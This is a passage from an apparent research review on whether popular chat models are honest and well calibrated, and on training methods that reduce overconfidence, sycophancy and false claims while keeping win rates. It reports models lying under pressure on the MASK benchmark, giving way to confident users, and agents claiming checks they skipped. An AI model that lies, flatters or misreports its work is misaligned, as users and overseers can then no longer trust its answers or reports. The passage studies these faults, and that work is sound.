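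Those differences are smaller than the effect of telling an already trained model about its user. Across 14 models, putting a one-paragraph profile of the user before the question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of seven points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

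## Do the best-ranked chat models also do best on tests of honesty?

In November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was the model people liked best in chat, and it also had the best score on a test that penalizes wrong answers. But across larger groups of models, popularity only weakly predicts whether a model's claims are true, and it may not predict at all whether the model will correct a user's false assumption.

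These comparisons are more current than the controlled experiments, but developers rarely publish enough about their training to show which stage made a model popular or honest.

### Small gaps at the top of the leaderboard

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, still ranks models by visitors' votes. On November 22, 2026, Arena (2026) listed 427 text models and 9.2 million votes. Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon came first and second. Anthropic had eight of the top 15 places and OpenAI had none.

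The ratings use a scale like the one for chess players, on which a lead of d points implies an expected win rate of

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

Carbon's rating was 1,527 and the 15th-ranked model's was 1,493. A 34-point lead implies that Carbon would win only 55% of comparisons between them, so differences in rank among the top models mean little.

A model can also rank high because it was trained to appeal to the voters. In April 2025, Meta entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick that it had customized for human preference, according to a statement from the leaderboard's operators quoted by Willison (2025). The operators said Meta should have made the customization clearer, and they changed their rules.

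### A test that penalizes guessing

AA-Omniscience is a test of difficult factual questions in areas such as law, health and software engineering. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and declining to answer doesn't change the score. If a model has probability p of being right, answering adds p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average, so it should answer only when p is above 50%. On a test that counts only right answers, it would do best to guess every time.

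The benchmark also reports a "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get right, including those it declined or answered partially. If a model gets 70 questions right and 18 wrong and declines 12, its hallucination rate is 18/30, or 60%, even though it got only 18% of all the questions wrong.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) lists the top three models on each measure. Some of the missing figures follow from the definitions, and the table marks these with an asterisk:

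| Model | Arena rank | Net score | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1 | 54 | 59%* | 5%* | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 2 | 46 or less* | 48% or less* | 2–4%* | 4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9 | 46 | 68% | 22%* | 69%* |

Fable 5.1 got the most questions right, but it also gave more than four times as many wrong answers as Carbon. It attempted about 90% of the questions, compared with 63% for Carbon. If Fable 5.1 knew everything Carbon knew, only about 35% of its extra answers were right, well below the break-even point of 50%. This estimate is rough because the two models won't know exactly the same facts. Their Arena ratings were only 25 points apart, so voters barely distinguished between two models that handle uncertainty very differently.

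A model can get a low hallucination rate just by declining to answer. On an earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis found the lowest rate, 1%, in MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model that probably declined nearly every question.

Earlier in the year, the two rankings didn't always have the same leaders. Around March 2026, Artificial Analysis gave Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview a net score of 33 and Claude Opus 4.6 a 14. But Opus 4.6 came first and Gemini 3.1 Pro third in Arena's April 8 ranking, reproduced in MUFG's *ArenaAI global ranking of top 40 AI language models* (2026). GPT-6 Astra led AA-Omniscience around September with a score of 44. It joined Arena's text ranking that month, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), but was not in the top 15 in November.

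Google's models have changed the most. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports that Gemini 3 Pro Preview got 54% of the questions right with a hallucination rate of 88%. The newer model, Carbon, got about 59% right with a rate of 11%. In October, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, so the figures aren't directly comparable. But such a large drop in the hallucination rate suggests that Carbon is much better at declining to answer, not just more knowledgeable. Google's models also reached the top of Arena, so a chatbot can decline to answer hard factual questions and still be popular.

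### Fact-checking the answers people voted on

AA-Omniscience uses different questions from the ones Arena's visitors ask, so in July 2026 Arena checked claims from its own conversations. It sampled about 130,000 text comparisons and 40,000 that involved web search. Software extracted more than 2 million checkable claims, and search agents estimated the probability that each was true. The answer with the higher average probability won the factual comparison. An answer with no checkable claims tied with one whose claims were true overall and beat one whose claims were false overall.

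In the text conversations, 87% of the claims were true, and models averaged five claims per answer. If errors were independent, about half of five-claim answers would contain at least one false claim (1 − 0.87⁵ ≈ 0.50). Errors probably cluster in answers to difficult questions, so the real share is likely lower.

Arena found a weak positive correlation between human preference and factual accuracy, and described the two as largely independent. When it combined them into one rating, most of the top models lost points as the weight on factuality increased. We would expect some of this from statistics alone, because models chosen for being the best on one measure will usually be closer to average on another that is only weakly related.

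OpenAI's GPT models and xAI's Grok models gained points or stayed level as factuality counted for more, while Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini models lost points or stayed level. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Baidu's Ernie 5.1 fell sharply. Human preference scores rose over time at nearly every company, but only OpenAI's flagship models also became steadily more factual. Google's most factual models were still the older Gemini 2.5 series.

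These results predate Gemini 4, so they don't conflict with Carbon's lead on AA-Omniscience. They also measure something different, since a model can do well on Arena's check without admitting ignorance. The check scores an answer by the average truth of its claims, so an answer with 18 true claims out of 20 beats one with 4 out of 5, even though it contains one more error.

### When the user is wrong

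A model can answer many factual questions correctly and still accept a false assumption in a question. Phare, a benchmark from the AI testing company Giskard, includes questions based on satirical news stories. One question is which country plans to send elite units to protect French institutions after an election. In a sample wrong answer, the model names Italy and describes a confidential agreement between the French and Italian leaders.

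*Good answers are not necessarily factual answers* (Dora, 2025), which announced the first Phare benchmark results, reported that the models users liked best were not necessarily the most resistant to factual errors. Giskard's *Phare LLM benchmark V2* (2025) later compared Phare scores with Arena ratings. A higher rating strongly predicted resistance to hallucination but had almost no link to whether a model challenged false claims or assumptions in a prompt. The second finding is uncertain because, according to the article's summary, more capable models did better on misinformation.

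Giskard suggests that people may prefer models that don't contradict them. That would explain the lack of a link between Arena rankings and honesty scores if more capable models were better at spotting false assumptions but the preference for agreement made models less likely to correct them. The link could also be missing because Arena's visitors rarely ask questions with false premises, so their votes don't depend on how models handle such questions.

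*Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025) also tests sycophancy more directly, by presenting 17 models with false or controversial claims in tones ranging from "Could it be true that..." to "I firmly believe that...". Ten were significantly less likely to reject a claim when the user sounded confident, with drops of up to 15%. Dora reports that Anthropic's models and the largest Llama models resisted the effect.

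All of those models date from early 2025 or before. In a more recent test by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 barely reacted to user profiles. It also led Arena's April 2026 ranking, so a model can top the ranking without being especially sensitive to who the user is.

Longer answers also have an advantage here. When Le Jeune and colleagues told the models to be brief, 11 of the 17 became significantly worse at resisting misinformation, by up to 20%. A correction often needs an explanation, so voters who prefer longer answers may sometimes choose the more truthful answer.

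### Measuring lies with MASK

A model that repeats a satirical story might be mistaken rather than lying. The MASK benchmark is designed to distinguish the two by comparing a model's answers about the same fact with and without pressure to lie.

Each example uses a statement with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. One prompt gives the model a reason to make a false claim about it. Separately, the researchers ask about the fact neutrally three times. For yes-or-no statements, they also ask two indirect questions to check for consistency. If the answers are consistent, they count as the model's belief. A judge model extracts the claim the tested model made under pressure, and a program compares it with that belief. An evasive answer doesn't count as a lie, and neither does a false claim from a model with no consistent belief.

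Ren and colleagues labeled 150 examples by hand, and their labels matched the automated ones 86.4% of the time. They also asked GPT-4o a follow-up question designed to remove the pressure. In 83.6% of cases, the benchmark's label matched whether GPT-4o then admitted to lying.

The table compares their results for ten models with the same models' places on Arena's November 2026 leaderboard:

| Model | Lied on MASK | Arena rank |
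|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.6% | 207 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 28.0% | 252 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33.4% | 204 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 42.9% | 175 |
| GPT-4.5 Preview | 43.5% | 96 |
| GPT-4o | 44.5% | 251 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 48.4% | 217 |
| o3-mini | 48.6% | 231 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 53.5% | 219 |
| Grok 2 | 63.0% | 250 |

The rank correlation between honesty and popularity is 0.27. With ten models, only a correlation of about 0.65 or more would be unlikely to arise by chance. Arena lists several versions of some models, and the correlation ranges from roughly 0.1 to 0.3 depending on which versions are used. Leaving out Llama 3.1 405B, which was honest but unpopular, raises it to 0.65 for the other nine. Ten older models are too few to settle the question, but they do show that a more popular model can be less honest. GPT-4.5 Preview, by far the most popular of the ten, lied considerably more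 often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Ren and colleagues also tested whether honesty rises with scale. Across 27 models, those trained with more compute tended to have more accurate beliefs (rank correlation of 0.87) but lower honesty scores (−0.60), meaning they lied more often under pressure.

The scoring may explain part of the negative correlation between scale and honesty. Suppose a small model has a consistent belief on 40% of the examples and lies on half of those. It then lies on 20% of all examples, for an honesty score of 80%. A larger model has a consistent belief on 90% and lies on 45% of those, or about 40% of all examples. It scores about 60%, even though it lies slightly less often when it has a consistent belief. Ren and colleagues found that larger models had consistent beliefs more often. The correlation is therefore good evidence that scale alone doesn't make models honest, but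 weaker evidence that scale makes them less honest.

### Capability can affect both scores

A broader test suggests that more capable models do behave better. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) evaluated 24 models in 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviors, grouped into honesty, safety, manipulation and three other categories. Models that did well on one behavior tended to do well on others, so a single alignment factor could summarize much of the variation. That factor had a correlation of 0.72 with a general index of AI capability, according to a summary by Failure First.

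Individual models didn't always follow this pattern. GPT-5 Mini ranked fifth for alignment, just ahead of Gemini 3 Pro. On Arena's November leaderboard, however, Gemini 3 Pro ranked 24th and a high-effort version of GPT-5 Mini ranked 187th. The alignment scores cover much more than honesty.

In October 2026, Arena also launched an Alignment Index to measure honesty in longer tasks. It covers problems such as false attribution and deceptive claims to have finished a job. Across 90,000 sessions in which 27 models worked as agents, Arena found that newer generations generally did better, but even leading models sometimes claimed to have performed checks they had skipped. Claude Opus 5.5 was among the highest scorers and also ranked fifth in chat. Grok 4.7 also scored high, but it had not reached the top 15 in the text ranking by late November, despite being listed since September.

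Suppose capability has a correlation of 0.6 with both popularity and honesty. The two would then have a correlation of 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 with no other connection between them. If the observed correlation were only 0.1, the correlation among equally capable models would be

(0.1 − 0.36) / (1 − 0.36) ≈ −0.41.

In this example, the more popular of two equally capable models would tend to be less honest, even though popular models were slightly more honest overall. Arena's weak positive correlation between votes and factual accuracy could hide such a trade-off, but it could also be weak because voters don't check facts.

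## Can calibration be repaired without losing win rate?

Researchers have mostly been able to repair calibration without losing win rate on the small open models they have tested. One remedy cut calibration error on exam questions by about two-thirds or more, and chat win rates changed by little more than a point in either direction. Other methods achieved less, and some have no evidence about chat quality. Researchers measured nearly all the calibration gains on exams, trivia and math problems, but measured win rates on open-ended chat prompts, so a model could do well on both and still sound too certain in ordinary conversation.

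### Correcting the reward

Leng and colleagues found that reward models favor high confidence scores even on bad answers, and they tried two ways to remove this bias from PPO.

The first, PPO-M, retrains the reward model. The team took roughly 2,500 pairs from each of 12 public preference datasets and made two copies of every answer, one with a random low confidence score attached and one with a random high score. Let R be the reward model's score, w the preferred answer and l the rejected one. The new loss is

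L = −log σ(R(w, high) − R(w, low)) − log σ(R(l, low) − R(l, high)).

The first term trains the reward model to score a preferred answer higher when it comes with high confidence, and the second trains it to score a rejected answer lower when it comes with high confidence. PPO then runs as usual, except that a quarter of the single-turn prompts include a request for a confidence score.

The second method, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its output during PPO. When an answer includes a confidence score s, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the software removes the score and gets a reward r for the answer alone. It compares r with a running average of recent rewards, r̄, and gives the model

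r + k · (r − r̄) · (s − 0.5), with k = 2.

An answer one point above average gains a point if the model stated full confidence and loses a point if it stated zero confidence. For an answer one point below average, the bonus and penalty are reversed.

These are the results for Llama 3 8B, with ECE and AUROC averaged over the six question sets that the team used to measure stated confidence:

| Method | Arena-Hard win rate | Average ECE | Average AUROC |
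|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 10.0% | 0.43 | 0.55 |
| PPO | 14.6% | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| PPO-M | 14.1% | 0.37 | 0.56 |
| PPO-C | 13.7% | 0.33 | 0.54 |

Both methods kept most of PPO's gain in win rate. Their losses of 0.5 and 0.9 points on Arena-Hard could be chance, because the benchmark has only 500 prompts and a win rate near 14% has a standard error of about 1.5 points. On Mistral 7B, PPO-M scored 0.6 points below PPO and PPO-C scored 0.9 points above it, while average ECE fell from 0.40 to 0.33 with PPO-M and 0.35 with PPO-C.

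Some evidence suggests a trade-off between calibration and win rate. With k at 0.5, PPO-C on Llama had a 14.7% win rate on Arena-Hard and scored 8.03 on MT-Bench, but its average ECE was no better than PPO's. Raising k to 1 and then 2 lowered ECE each time, while the Arena-Hard win rate fell to 13.8% and then 13.7%, and the MT-Bench score fell to 7.91 and then 7.87.

Part of the drop in MT-Bench score may come from the repeated request for a confidence score. PPO-M scored 8.05 when the team added the request to a quarter of the single-turn prompts, 7.88 when they added it to half, and 7.74 when they added it to all of them. A developer could probably reduce the drop by varying the wording of the request.

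The AUROC results are less encouraging. With direct answers, the averages barely moved on Llama, and PPO-M's fell from 0.54 to 0.52 on Mistral, although Leng and colleagues write that both methods consistently raise AUROC. The models mostly learned to state lower confidence on everything. On CommonsenseQA, PPO-C lowered Llama's implied average confidence from about 94% to 82%, close to its 77% accuracy, but its confidence was no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. On the GSM8K math problems, answered without reasoning, the model was right 10% of the time and still stated about 91% confidence.

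The PPO-C bonus helps explain this because it is linear in s. The best score is therefore 10 whenever the model expects an above-average answer and 0 whenever it expects a below-average one. A score of 6 is never the best choice, even for an answer with a 60% chance of being right. PPO-M's loss likewise only compares high scores with low ones. Combining the two methods gave a win rate of 14.7% but raised average ECE to 0.44, worse than with ordinary PPO.

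### The same correction for DPO

A DPO model acts as its own reward model, so the PPO-M loss can be applied to it directly. CDPO replaces R with β · h, the reward implied by how far training has raised an answer's probability, and adds the two confidence terms to the ordinary DPO loss. CDPO keeps the ordinary loss so that the model still favors the answers raters preferred.

The team applied CDPO to a version of Mistral 7B that had already been through DPO. As a control, they gave the same model more ordinary DPO on the same pairs:

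| Mistral 7B | Arena-Hard win rate | Average ECE | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| After DPO | 13.4% | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| More DPO on the calibration pairs | 14.3% | 0.32 | 0.54 |
| CDPO on the calibration pairs | 15.9% | 0.26 | 0.61 |

This is the best result for any of the three methods, since win rate, ECE and AUROC all improved. But the extra DPO alone produced about half of the drop in ECE, so the confidence terms account only for the rest and for the higher AUROC. On Llama 3 8B, the extra DPO made little difference, and CDPO lowered average ECE from 0.50 to 0.33.

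CDPO also made some results worse. On the SciQ science questions, Mistral was less well calibrated with CDPO (ECE 0.10) than with extra DPO (0.01). When Llama reasoned step by step, it was less accurate after CDPO than after DPO, scoring 57% rather than 65% at counting objects and 53% rather than 58% on GSM8K. Leng and colleagues acknowledge some loss of performance and suggest tuning the method specifically for DPO.

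None of these methods requires anyone to mark answers right or wrong, so developers can use them with ordinary chat data. The training pairs were general preference data, not practice questions from the six tests, so the gains carried over to new tasks. The methods' weakness is that they treat the preferred answer as the correct one. When raters choose a polished wrong answer, the corrected reward model learns to reward high confidence in that answer.

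### Capping the margin in DPO

Huang and colleagues changed the loss instead. DPO keeps rewarding a wider gap between the preferred and rejected answers, however wide it already is. With Δ for the gap that training has opened, as before, their bounded version is

L = −log σ(min(βΔ, M)), where M = 3.8 · exp(−H / log V).

H is the entropy of the reference model's distribution over the first token of its answer, and V is the number of tokens in its vocabulary. Once βΔ reaches the ceiling M, the loss for that pair stops changing, so the pair no longer affects the model. The ceiling is 3.8 when the reference model is certain of its first token and falls toward 1.4 as H approaches its maximum. Training therefore pushes less on prompts where the reference model is less certain.

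Here are the results for Mistral 7B Instruct on the same factual questions as before, with 95% again the threshold for a confident error:

| Passes through 3,000 pairs | Confident errors, DPO | Confident errors, bounded DPO | Accuracy, DPO → bounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,630 | 1,591 | 47.6% → 47.6% |
| 3 | 1,890 | 1,612 | 46.8% → 47.5% |
| 8 | 2,409 | 1,559 | 43.8% → 47.6% |
| 10 | 2,137 | 1,480 | 42.9% → 47.6% |

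Bounding the loss removed 35% of the confident errors after eight passes and 2.4% after one pass, which is closer to how developers train. With Anthropic's HH conversations instead of UltraFeedback, the reduction after one pass was 5.3%.

The small early effect is consistent with the formula. When βΔ reaches 3.8, ordinary DPO's weight on a pair's gradient has already fallen to about 4% of its starting value, so a ceiling at 3.8 has little effect until training has gone on for a long time.

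The model made 1,615 confident errors before any of this training, so bounded DPO mainly prevented new damage and did not undo the overconfidence from Mistral's earlier post-training. The effect on ECE is unclear because the paper gives two values, 0.279 and 0.362, for what appears to be the same model after one pass. ECE is 0.363 after ten passes, so it either rose considerably or barely changed.

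The ceiling may also not need to depend on entropy. In a pilot with 2,000 questions, ordinary DPO produced 153 confident errors, a fixed ceiling produced 142, and nine versions of the entropy-based ceiling produced between 138 and 143. Mistral's first-token entropy on factual questions averages about 0.9, which lowers a ceiling of 3.8 only to about 3.5, so the entropy-based ceiling is close to a fixed one in practice.

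Huang and colleagues checked for side effects with MMLU, GSM8K and ARC-Challenge. After ten passes, bounded DPO scored 62.7% on MMLU, against 61.8% for ordinary DPO, and two points higher on GSM8K. These exams do not measure chat quality, which bounded DPO could plausibly reduce. Qu and colleagues got their best win rates from almost the opposite change, adjusting β so that the loss would keep responding to the preference pairs.

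### Adjusting confidence after training

Temperature scaling changes no weights at all. If the model gives option i a raw score z_i, its adjusted probability is

p_i = exp(z_i / τ) / Σ_j exp(z_j / τ).

The developer fits the single number τ on questions with known answers, usually by minimizing the average of −log p for the correct option. The ranking of the options stays the same, so the model still picks the same answer. If the software uses τ only to compute confidence and not to generate text, the chatbot's replies don't change, so its win rate doesn't either.

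Each τ fits only one kind of question, as Xiao and colleagues found when they tried theirs on a new exam. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, suggest three reasons: one number may be too crude, the fixed model may have no temperature that suits every subject, and the result may depend too much on the labeled questions used to fit τ.

Their method, CALM, addresses all three. It gives each token i its own temperature τ_i and an added shift b_i, so that the probability becomes proportional to exp(z_i/τ_i + b_i). It then trains the model and these adjustments together in two nested steps:

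- The inner step trains the model's weights to predict correct answers under the current adjustments, using the ordinary SFT loss.
- The outer step changes the adjustments to increase the entropy of the model's predictions on separate questions, without using the answers to those questions.

Solving the two steps exactly would require second derivatives for billions of weights. CALM instead takes a few ordinary training steps to estimate how far the model is from the inner optimum, then penalizes that distance.

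CALM's outer step raises entropy, which makes an overconfident model less sure, and its inner step keeps the model from drifting all the way to random guessing. But the outer step lowers confidence without comparing it to accuracy, so there is no guarantee that the process stops where the two are equal. Separate temperatures and shifts can also change which answer comes first, which ordinary temperature scaling never does.

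Jin and colleagues report that their method gives good calibration on both multiple-choice and open-ended questions, and that its advantage over other methods is clearest outside the training domain. For open-ended questions, they sampled several answers, grouped those with the same meaning and used each group's share as the model's confidence. This approach still requires questions with a correct answer.

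Other fixes that leave the weights unchanged often remove correct answers along with errors. Huang and colleagues tested several on balanced sets of confident errors and confident correct answers. When a method had to keep at least 97% of the correct answers, most removed less than a tenth of the errors. A prompt encouraging Qwen3-8B to hedge removed 75% of its confident errors but kept only 65% of its correct answers. Asking Tülu 3's DPO model to reconsider removed almost every confident error, but also 98% of the correct answers.

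### A short course of exam questions

The strongest evidence that calibration can improve with little drop in win rate comes from calibration-aware fine-tuning (CFT). Xiao and colleagues took four finished chat models and trained each for five passes over 3,000 multiple-choice questions from the three exam collections. The loss was −log π(correct letter | question), the same as in SFT.

| Model | ECE on the same exams | ECE on ARC-Challenge | AlpacaEval win rate | Arena-Hard win rate |
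|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.195 → 0.024 | 0.121 → 0.069 | 21.4% → 22.6% | 44.6% → 45.0% |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.142 → 0.038 | 0.085 → 0.033 | 2.6% → 2.6% | 1.0% → 1.0% |
| Olmo 2 7B | 0.156 → 0.054 | 0.133 → 0.023 | 24.2% → 22.9% | 19.4% → 19.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.201 → 0.065 | 0.132 → 0.042 | 26.0% → 26.8% | 18.9% → 18.3% |

No win rate changed by more than 1.3 points, and accuracy rose slightly on both sets of exams. In three of the four model families, CFT models won 46% to 52% of direct comparisons with the originals on AlpacaEval prompts. For Olmo, the CFT model won 62%, which is hard to reconcile with its slightly lower score on the standard version of the test.

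CFT beat temperature scaling on the original exams for every model. On ARC-Challenge, it was much better than temperature scaling for Olmo and Mistral, about equal for Tülu, and slightly worse for Vicuna (0.033 against 0.022). So some of the gain carries over to new questions, but ARC-Challenge is also a multiple-choice exam. The researchers leave free-form answers to future work, and a model that has learned to spread its probability over four letters may be just as overconfident as before when it writes a name or a paragraph.

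### When higher accuracy makes calibration harder

To raise accuracy further, a second version, RCFT, also trained the model to predict the text of the questions. Tülu's accuracy on the exams rose from 62% to 83% with RCFT, compared with 64% with CFT. But some of the calibration error returned, with an ECE of 0.090 after RCFT and 0.024 after CFT.

That ECE already reflects an extra loss term meant to limit the damage to calibration. In each round of training, the algorithm sorts the questions into bins by the model's highest confidence and uses the accuracy in each bin as the target for the model's confidence in its top option. The extra term penalizes the squared difference between the target and the actual confidence. Training with the text-prediction loss alone reached 90% accuracy but gave poor calibration, while training with the calibration penalty alone brought ECE almost to zero but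 left the model guessing at random.

Xiao and colleagues explain the trade-off with a threshold a*, the highest accuracy that a model of a given kind can reach with perfect calibration. Below the threshold, a model can become better calibrated without losing accuracy. For a model with accuracy a in this range, their theory puts ECE between zero and 2(a* − a). Above the threshold, some calibration error is unavoidable.

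The last part is true by definition, because a* is the highest accuracy compatible with zero error. The theory doesn't determine how high a* is for a real model, and the researchers call finding it an open problem. RCFT's results could also simply mean that the model became too specialized in these exams. On ARC-Challenge, Tülu's accuracy was 79.9% after RCFT and 80.0% after CFT, so the extra accuracy did not transfer to that benchmark.

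### SFT after reinforcement learning

Xie and colleagues recommend a similar repair for models whose last training stage was reinforcement learning. Their SFT model is an example of this repair. It started from Qwen3-4B, which had already been through GRPO, and SFT lowered its ECE from 0.163 to 0.034.

For math and trivia, the model answers each question, and the developer trains it to imitate its correct solutions. Training on its own solutions raised its accuracy from 92.5% to 94.6%, while training on the original GSM8K solutions lowered it to 83.1%.

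The researchers then had the model look up documents for a trivia question when its confidence fell below a threshold. Before the repair, its confidence was almost always near 0 or 1, so raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions that triggered a search only from 25% to 31%. After the repair, the share ranged from 2% to 84%. With the threshold at 0.7, the repaired model searched for 58% of the questions and achieved 95% of the accuracy gain from searching for every question.

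This experiment supports the method less strongly than CFT's results do. Because the training and test questions came from the same benchmarks, the results don't show whether the model's confidence would be reliable elsewhere. None of the benchmarks measures chat quality either, and SFT can lower it. SimPO's win rate fell when Meng and colleagues added an SFT loss. That loss trained the model to imitate long chat answers during preference training, whereas CFT trained on single letters afterward, so the size of any drop probably depends on how much the examples change the way the model writes.

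### Paying the model for accurate confidence

Where a program can check the answer, developers can build calibration into reinforcement learning itself. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), Mehul Damani and colleagues call their version RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model reasons, answers, and states a probability q that its answer is right. With y = 1 for a right answer and y = 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

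y − (q − y)².

The first part rewards a correct answer, and the second is a Brier penalty on the stated probability. A right answer at 90% confidence scores 0.99. A wrong answer scores −0.81 at 90% confidence but only −0.01 at 10%. Unlike the linear bonus in PPO-C, the Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so stating 60% maximizes the expected reward when the answer has a 60% chance of being right.

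On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, the ECE was 0.37 with a reward for correctness alone and 0.03 with RLCR, while accuracy was about a point lower with RLCR. RLCR also helped on datasets outside the training domain, but it left much more calibration error there, lowering the average ECE from 0.46 to 0.21.

*Rewarding Doubt* (2025), by Paul Stangel and colleagues, uses a logarithmic score instead: log q for a right answer given with confidence q, and log(1 − q) for a wrong one. This penalizes near-certain errors much more heavily. The penalty for a wrong answer is 2.3 at 90% confidence and 4.6 at 99%, while RLCR's penalty never exceeds 1. The researchers found that calibration improved, including on new tasks without further training. On its own, however, the logarithmic score is perfect for both a right answer at 100% confidence and a wrong answer at 0%, so something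 else has to keep the answers accurate. RLCR does this with a separate reward for correctness.

Even with a proper reward, training may have few low-confidence answers to reinforce, because small reasoning models rarely state low confidence, as Wang and colleagues found. If a model does so 5% of the time and the algorithm samples eight answers per question, about two-thirds of the groups of eight will contain no low-confidence answer. Such a model may first need training examples that state low confidence.

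The larger obstacle is that RLCR and *Rewarding Doubt* both require answers that can be marked right or wrong, and most requests for advice, explanations or writing have no single right answer. A developer could mix checkable questions into preference training and hope that the better calibration carries over to chat, but the published tests of these two methods cover question answering and math, not win rates on AlpacaEval or Arena-Hard. PPO-M can use any chat prompt because it requires only a preference, but the model's confidence then tracks what raters liked.

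## Can truthfulness and resistance to sycophancy be trained without losing win rate?

Two research teams have cut the share of false claims in a chatbot's answers by about 40% while keeping its win rate at or near its starting level. Both needed more than a fact check to keep the answers useful, because models trained on accuracy alone tended to lose comparisons. The evidence on sycophancy is weaker. Win rates aren't reported for the main training remedies, and tests of other remedies show that models that give in less to users often also become less willing to accept good evidence.

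### Turning fact checks into preference pairs

Human raters miss many factual errors, but software can look claims up. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, used this to build preference pairs without human labels:

- The model writes several answers to one prompt, such as ten short biographies of the same person.
- GPT-3.5 splits each answer into individual claims.
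- A smaller model checks each claim against a Wikipedia article, and the share of supported claims becomes the answer's score.
- For every two answers with different scores, the higher-scoring one becomes the preferred answer.

Ten biographies of one person give up to 45 pairs, so 296 people were enough for about 13,000. The team then trained the model on these pairs with DPO.

A second version needs no reference text. It turns each claim into a question, such as what instrument Yo-Yo Ma plays, and has a base model answer it 20 times. The claim's score is the share of the 20 answers that match the most common one. This works only to the extent that the base model's confidence tracks its accuracy.

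| Llama 2 7B | Biographies, right / wrong claims | Medical answers, right / wrong claims |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 12.2 / 5.2 | 11.8 / 6.8 |
| Meta's RLHF chat model | 19.0 / 6.4 | 9.6 / 5.5 |
| DPO, Wikipedia-checked pairs | 17.1 / 2.0 | 12.5 / 3.5 |
| DPO, confidence-based pairs | 11.3 / 2.1 | 11.4 / 4.8 |

By an automatic checker's count, training on the Wikipedia-checked pairs cut wrong claims by roughly half or more compared with SFT, and increased correct ones. Human fact-checkers also found a gain for an older Llama model, whose accuracy on biographies rose from 58% to 85%. But GPT-4 judged the new answers less conversational than the SFT model's in 31 of 40 cases, and some biographies no longer followed chronological order. Tian and colleagues did not measure win rates, which could easily have suffered.

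### Mixing factual pairs with ordinary ones

In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) measured both factual accuracy and win rate. They first found that training on more accurate answers can make a model less accurate. When they ranked a 7-billion-parameter model's own biographies by a fact check and trained the model on them with DPO, its share of correct claims rose from 37.9% to 41.6%. When the preferred biographies instead came from a version of the model that could look facts up, the share fell from 35.7% to 23.5%, probably because many of those facts were new to the model.

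Their full method therefore relies on the model's own knowledge. The model sorts instructions into those that need factual answers and those that don't, such as a request for a story about a pig on the moon. SFT uses the base model's answers for the factual instructions and human answers for the rest. DPO then combines ordinary helpfulness pairs with fact-checked pairs for the factual instructions. The team dropped fact-checked pairs in which one answer was much more helpful than the other, so that the model would mostly learn accuracy from those that remained.

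They tested this on Llama 2 70B. The win rates are for AlpacaEval prompts, against a model with ordinary SFT and DPO:

| Training | Win rate | Right / wrong claims per biography | Share right, biographies | Share right, AlpacaEval's factual prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 27.1% | 21.1 / 26.8 | 44.7% | 38.6% |
| Ordinary DPO | 50.0% | 24.6 / 35.0 | 42.3% | 41.6% |
| DPO, fact-checked pairs only | 40.8% | 19.8 / 23.9 | 47.1% | 48.2% |
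| DPO, both kinds of pairs | 51.7% | 23.7 / 30.3 | 44.9% | 45.0% |
| FLAME (both kinds, plus the new SFT) | 51.2% | 25.9 / 28.5 | 47.9% | 48.7% |

Ordinary DPO added 3.5 correct claims and 8.2 incorrect ones to the average biography. Training on fact-checked pairs alone reversed this but lost much of the gain in win rate. With both kinds of pairs, the model was more accurate than with ordinary DPO and won just as often (51.2% on 805 prompts is a tie). Adding the fact-checked pairs also raised both scores the team used for TruthfulQA, but these measure word overlap with reference answers, so they are weak evidence that the benefit extends to questions about common misconceptions.

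FLAME's biographies still contained more wrong claims than right ones. One reason may be that preferred answers can include errors, and DPO raises the probability of those errors along with the rest of the answer. *Mask-DPO* (2025) addresses this by checking each sentence, so that the model learns only from the correct sentences in preferred answers and the incorrect ones in rejected answers.

### Why precision is not enough

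A model can raise its factual precision by writing less or by switching to a topic it knows better. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) saw both problems in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, where they used reinforcement learning to train models to reason before answering. When asked who Leon Wildes is, one early model said he was an immigration attorney and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

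They proposed a reward with three parts:

F/(T + 1) + λ · log(1 + F) + μ · B

T is the number of claims in the answer, and F is the number of those claims that a web search supports. The first term is close to precision, and the second rewards detail. B is 1 if a judge model prefers the answer to one from the starting model, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a short answer makes five claims, all true, and a fuller one makes 25, of which 20 are true. On the first term alone, the short answer scores higher, 0.83 to 0.77. With a detail weight of λ = 0.1, the fuller answer scores higher, 1.07 to 1.01. It also scores higher with λ = 0 and μ = 0.1, 0.87 to 0.83, if the judge prefers the fuller answer to the starting model's but does not prefer the short one to it.

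The team trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with different versions of the reward and averaged the results over six sets of factual questions. GPT-4o judged the win rates against the starting model:

| Training | Claims that were right | Right claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| SFT on the most precise of ten answers | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
| SFT, then DPO on fact-checked pairs | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
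| Reward for precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
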